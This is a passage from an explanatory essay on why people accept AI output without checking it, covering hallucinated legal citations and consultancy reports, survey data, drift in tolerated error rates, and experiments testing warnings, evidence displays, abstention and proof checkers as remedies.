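Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer. If a lawyer needed 15 minutes for each of the 20 cases, the check would cost $1,500. Hicks reports research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. These errors look like ordinary legal writing. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer responded to a complaint about invented quotations by removing the quotation marks but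 leaving the false descriptions of the cases. This removed the error that was easiest to prove, but the brief was still wrong about the law.

### Consultants, police and prosecutors

Clients often can't check a consulting firm's work as easily as a judge can look up a citation. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on a system for penalising welfare recipients. A University of Sydney academic had noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed.

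The refund shows that the client still regarded the errors as a breach. The unchanged recommendations are harder to interpret. They may have rested on sound evidence elsewhere in the report, or the references may never have mattered to the argument, and only a fresh review of the evidence could settle which. Other consulting firms had a clear warning, but in June 2026 Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported that a KPMG report also contained many AI hallucinations. Publicity therefore did not prevent every repetition, though one later case doesn't show that the industry ignored the warning.

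British public bodies have had similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises an investigation that found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a "tear-jerking" statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The officer was no longer on frontline duty afterwards, which addressed one person's lapse. The Court of Appeal also gave every other officer a rule to follow by saying that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

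In another case, a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The precedent apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). If so, an organisation could ban chatbots and its staff might still rely on AI answers that appear above their search results.

### What surveys show about unchecked use

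Court cases show only the errors that somebody caught, so surveys help estimate how common unchecked use is. The best-known figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In Wright's words, two in three reported "relying on AI outputs without evaluating the information it provides". About half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

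The figure does not mean that two-thirds of AI answers go unchecked, because a person may check some answers and not others. Relying on an unchecked answer can be sensible, for instance when it suggests a title for an internal meeting. The second figure does not show that AI increased the number of mistakes, because people also make mistakes without it.

Most of the AI users whom Oyemike and colleagues surveyed in Kenya and Nigeria said they verified AI answers, but they may check some and accept others unchecked. A newer GWI survey found that some British business leaders had acted on a wrong AI insight, but it doesn't show whether they had failed to check it or had checked it and missed the problem.

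A more useful survey would ask people what the last AI answer they used at work was for, whether and how they checked it, and what the consequences of an error would have been. Repeating the survey every year would let researchers see whether people were checking less on the same kinds of task, which a single survey can't show, however much unchecked use it finds.

### Reasoned tolerance or a drifting standard

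Organisations may also keep an unreliable tool because they have decided that its benefits outweigh its errors. Charlotin takes a similar view of AI in law. In Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, he says that the extra work hallucinations cause him is acceptable and that AI has improved access to justice. Even after counting more than 2,300 cases, he told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

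Organisations may also accept an unreliable tool because its benefits outweigh its errors, rather than through drift. If an AI saves the analyst's company $200 per clause and its errors cost $100 per clause on average, the company is better off keeping it, even if everyone knows it makes mistakes. People who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably accept a higher error rate than a law firm would, since their alternative is often no help at all.

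But a decision can make sense for the person making it and still leave others worse off. Liu and colleagues point out that when lawyers don't verify their citations, opponents and courts have to do it instead. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing lawyers had spent on the fabrications. A lawyer who weighs only the 20 minutes saved against the chance of a small fine leaves out most of the cost.

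The timing of an error limit also matters, because a limit chosen after the errors come to light can be set to allow any number of them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 penalty for the misconduct involving the invented material. A 10 percent error rate might be acceptable in a first draft, but the lawyer offered the figure as a defence after filing the papers.

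Suppose the analyst's company decides in advance to accept an error rate of up to 5 percent on easy clauses, and has a lawyer check a large sample every month. Over six months, the measured rate is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 percent. The rate passes the limit in the third month, which gives the manager a reason to act. But if the manager compares each month only with the one before, the rate rises by just one point each time, and there never seems to be a reason to act. NASA's engineers made this kind of comparison when they judged new damage to the O-rings against old damage.

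The company might still have a good reason to raise its limit. For example, the lawyer might find that the extra errors were all too small to affect a forecast. If the company knew only that no forecast had gone badly wrong yet, that would be much weaker evidence that the errors did little harm, especially if nobody had looked into the forecasts that missed.

Recording each decision to accept an unreliable tool helps, but it is not enough. NASA documented its acceptance of damaged O-rings on the space shuttle in formal reviews, yet it still came to tolerate more damage over time. An auditor would therefore need to check the reasons a company gave for each decision, and whether it had specified any result that would make it stop using the tool.

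Reasoned tolerance should also vary with the stakes. A company that has weighed the costs would check a clause worth $2 million more carefully than one worth $2,000, and would check less after measuring that the AI had improved. If staff skip the check equally often on both kinds of clause, they are probably following a habit.

A company with many departments could test whether its standard for acceptable errors is drifting. It could measure each department's error rate, ask each manager in advance what rate would be too high, and then tell a randomly chosen half of the managers their department's rate. Where the rate was above the manager's own limit, a department with a reasoned policy should start checking more or stop using the tool for that work. The standard would be drifting if the managers who learned their rate raised their limits instead, without any new evidence about how much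 harm the errors do.

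## What makes people check, and what does not

A department that finds too many AI errors can stop using the tool or try to get its staff to catch more of them. Researchers have tested several remedies, from one-line warnings to AI systems that sometimes decline to answer. A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice, but many remedies make people accept less of both.

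Suppose the analyst and her AI system disagree about 100 clauses, and the AI is right about 80 of them. A remedy that makes her 20 percentage points less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, prevents 4 mistakes and causes 16. As with AI help for reviewers, the remedy's value depends on how often the AI is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, such a remedy improves her decisions only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

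### Warnings and friction

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time.

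One group saw plain advice, another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red and pink. The last group saw the AI's reasoning but not its final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
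|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points, and leaving out the answer reduced it by 19. They also reduced acceptance of right advice, by 14 and 8 points respectively, although these smaller drops could be due to chance. If all four estimates are accurate, highlighting would improve people's decisions only if the AI were right in fewer than 56 percent of disagreements (18 / (18 + 14)). For leaving out the answer, the limit is about 70 percent.

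The reminder was the only remedy that moved both columns in the right direction. The ratio of right to wrong advice accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues tested this ratio twelve times, for three remedies, on the LSAT and under three ways of scoring the jar estimates, so one result like this could easily be chance. No remedy improved the ratio on the jars. When the advice left out the final number, many people apparently decided that the sum was not worth doing. They were less likely to move towards the advice, whether it would have helped them (67 percent instead of 91) or not (57 percent instead of 85).

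Even if the reminder worked, its effect may not last. Participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Participants also weren't supposed to look anything up, so they could only "verify" an answer by thinking about it again.

In other studies, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the common remedies. In one, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because a general warning lowers the analyst's opinion of every answer equally, whereas she can tell which answers to doubt if she knows that her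 system often misses exceptions in appendices.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought the idea into research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, they recruited 200 people and tested obstacles that slow users down, such as a timer that blocks a quick response. When a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations. However, people disliked the obstacles, and those already inclined to think hard benefited most. If a company imposed cognitive forcing on everyone, the staff who skip checks most often might therefore benefit least.

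Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had to answer first did worse than the others once the AI had failed completely. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with about 80 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly.

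In the first experiment, people saw the AI's judgement automatically on half of the pairs and had to ask for it on the rest, which they did only about a quarter of the time. When they asked, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Having to ask made people slightly less accurate on pairs the AI got right and perhaps slightly more accurate on pairs it got wrong. Overall accuracy did not change measurably.

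In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's judgement and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score then followed the AI less, so they made more mistakes when the AI was right. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the advice.

In the third experiment, people decided first and saw the AI's judgement only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they switched to the AI's answer 59 percent of the time if it was right and 16 percent if it was wrong. These figures can overstate how well people judged, because they leave out the pairs on which a person and the AI made the same mistake and no advice appeared. The next table includes those pairs, using the researchers' breakdown of all decisions.

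| When people saw the AI's judgement | Final errors where the AI was right | Final errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 6% | 28% |
| Only after they disagreed with it | 4% | 38% |

People who saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer made better use of it when it was right, but they also made more of the same errors as the AI. Because the AI was right so often, their overall accuracy was 93.2 percent. This was slightly higher than the AI's own accuracy but not measurably higher than when the advice was always shown.

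Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice reduces reliance on right and wrong advice alike. The first two experiments support this better than the third. Each person saw only three wrong AI judgements per block of 40 pairs, so the estimates for wrong advice are rough. None of the three designs clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. Thinking first gives people their own opinion, but if they cannot check the answer, they still have little basis for deciding whether their opinion or the AI's is better.

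### Evidence instead of verdicts

Showing people the evidence behind an answer has better support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The researchers compared the groups on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time.

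When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw search results and selected quotations judged 79.3 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0 percent correctly, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided people, so the quotations did no measurable harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict judged 86 percent correctly when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Search results without the quotations made no difference in either case.

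Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations passed both tests. One reason may be that the AI can reach a wrong verdict by reasoning badly about sound quotations, and a person who sees only the quotations then has a chance to reason better. That chance is smaller if the AI picked misleading quotations.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers later retested people from the same pool, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were alone. A company that tested a display on new staff would need to test it again once those staff had experience.

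In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, between 10 and 28 percent of people clicked on them. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a little extra effort can discourage many people from looking at evidence.

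Participants used 73 percent of the AI's right verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones, and otherwise said that more research was needed. These shares were about the same whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. That agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence matters more than the AI's reasoning. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. In the two groups with explanations, 55 and 57 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent in the group without explanations, so people may partly substitute a written explanation for the reading it was meant to support.

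The documents did not name their sources, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. Statistics, like fluent prose, can make a weak source or a wrong answer look reliable.

Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer.

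| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a source seemed to support the AI, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept right advice and about eight times as likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the comparison shows only a correlation. Physicians who were already convinced by the AI may have been more willing to see its sources as supporting it.

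Paying attention to the sources was still sensible. The AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 66 percent of the others. Answers that seemed to have support led to 93 corrections and 15 losses, which is a net benefit unless the losses are much more serious. But Chanda and colleagues showed the AI's answer along with its sources, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that people might resist wrong answers better if they saw only the sources.

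A good evidence display would show the analyst the price-adjustment clause, the cap and the exception side by side and leave her to decide what they imply. If she couldn't interpret the exception, she would at least know which paragraph to send to the lawyer.

### An AI that declines to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can help users choose which problems to send for expensive checks. Suppose it reads 100 hard clauses and would misread 15. It declines 20, including 10 it would have misread, and the analyst sends those 20 to the lawyer. At the earlier prices, the reviews cost 4,000 and avoid losses of 10 × 0.95 × 2,000 = 19,000, a net gain of 15,000. If she sent all 100 clauses, the net gain would be only 8,500, because most of the fees would be spent reviewing correct answers. If the AI instead declined 20 clauses at random, they would include about three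 errors, and the net gain would be 1,700.

How much abstention helps therefore depends on how well the AI can identify its doubtful answers. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did this fairly well. The 280 sentences on which it was least confident made up 15 percent of the set but accounted for almost half of the fact-checker's errors. Replacing its verdicts on these sentences with the majority view of unaided people raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. Using the majority view of people who had seen the quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

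Withholding AI advice on some decisions can also affect how often people accept it on others. In a personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, everyone got advice on the last two decisions, but for some people the AI had withheld it on two earlier ones. The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest accepted 53.3 percent of the final advice if the AI had withheld advice earlier, and 38.2 percent if it had not. The other 340 accepted 68.1 percent if it had and 73.4 percent if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

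Abstention seems to have kept confident people from losing patience with the AI, rather than making them trust it more. Before the first abstention, self-rated experts accepted about the same share of advice on questions they had answered badly, whether or not their AI would later abstain. After that point, they accepted 67 percent if their AI sometimes abstained and 41 percent if it never did. The researchers think evaluating constant advice is tiring. But in their analysis, lower mental effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of it remains unexplained.

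All the advice in this experiment was right, so the experiment tests only whether people keep accepting good advice. People whose AI sometimes abstains might also become more willing to accept the wrong answers it still gives, because they assume it abstains whenever an answer is uncertain. That would be a serious problem with systems that are often confident and wrong. A future experiment could test for it by including some wrong advice.

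### A traffic light for physicians

A system can mark doubtful advice instead of withholding it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians with training in AI. Each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

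Physicians in the treatment group saw a general cue, which was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. They also saw case-specific cues, which were an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

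The result is promising, though the true effect could be quite small. The score combines all six cases, so it does not show whether physicians got better at resisting bad recommendations or at using good ones. The trial also does not show which of the two cues helped. The evidence on general warnings suggests that the traffic light did more, because it showed physicians which recommendations to doubt.

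The traffic light also gave people three further opinions, so it did more than prompt them to think. Those models could probably spot the planted errors easily, because nothing would have led them to make the same errors themselves. If ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own because a case is confusing, the other models may make the same mistake, and the light may be green. Repeating the trial with naturally occurring errors would reveal more about ordinary use.

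### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on an answer without judging the argument for it. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions and the steps already proved. The part of the program that does this is small, and people have scrutinized it for years, so a proof it accepts is almost certainly valid, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

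A proof checker makes d almost 1 and c almost zero in the rule for when checking is worthwhile. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof, assess its style or know how often its author is wrong. Like the path drawn through the maze, the proof lets someone confirm an answer they could not have found, but here a machine does the checking.

The checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone wrote it in a formal language but forgot to exclude zero, an AI could disprove the formal version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would show nothing about Fermat's theorem. Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. That is usually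 far less work than reading the proof, but someone outside the field may not be able to do it.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45 percent of them came with checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Readers of those roughly 325 papers can leave the argument to the proof checker and concentrate on what the theorem says. For the other 400 or so, experts have to follow the arguments themselves or wait for someone to formalise them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the three papers because of a sign error. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof checker will not accept a step that depends on it.

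Few everyday questions can be fully checked this way. A spreadsheet could check that a 4 percent fall follows from the index, the cap and the quantity ordered, but not that the formula includes the exception in the appendix or that the exception covers this supplier. Still, the analyst could then ask the lawyer to check one line of the formula instead of four paragraphs of prose.

### Matching remedies to causes

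Efforts to make people check AI advice are likely to fail if they address the wrong reason for not checking. If checking takes too long or is unlikely to reveal an error, a reminder to check does not solve either problem. Quotations beside the answer can make checking faster and more effective for people who can interpret them, and a proof checker can help even people who cannot. If the person checking would not bear the loss from an error, paying them for accuracy may give them a reason to spend the time.

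If fluent prose or a confident tone misleads people, they need a cue that appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. An AI system can provide one by showing evidence without a verdict, declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or attaching warnings to specific answers. Making people wait or think longer helps only if they know enough to notice the error.

When people trust a tool too much because they never see its mistakes, they need feedback, or measured error rates for the kind of question they ask. The analyst can't learn how often last year's answers were wrong from the evidence for today's answer. When the cause is social pressure, what colleagues see and what managers reward need to change. Making checking visible worked well in Biswas's simulation, but nobody has run a comparable test in real teams, and it would achieve little if deadlines still left no time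 to check.

The analyst's company could find out which cause matters most before it buys anything. It could give staff old clauses that the lawyer has already read, including some that the AI misread, and plenty of time to check the AI's readings. If staff find most of the errors, the usual problem is probably time, motivation or habit, and the company could try longer deadlines. If they miss most of the errors, more time won't help much. The company could then show them the relevant passages and repeat the test with different clauses. If they still miss the errors, it should send such clauses to the lawyer.
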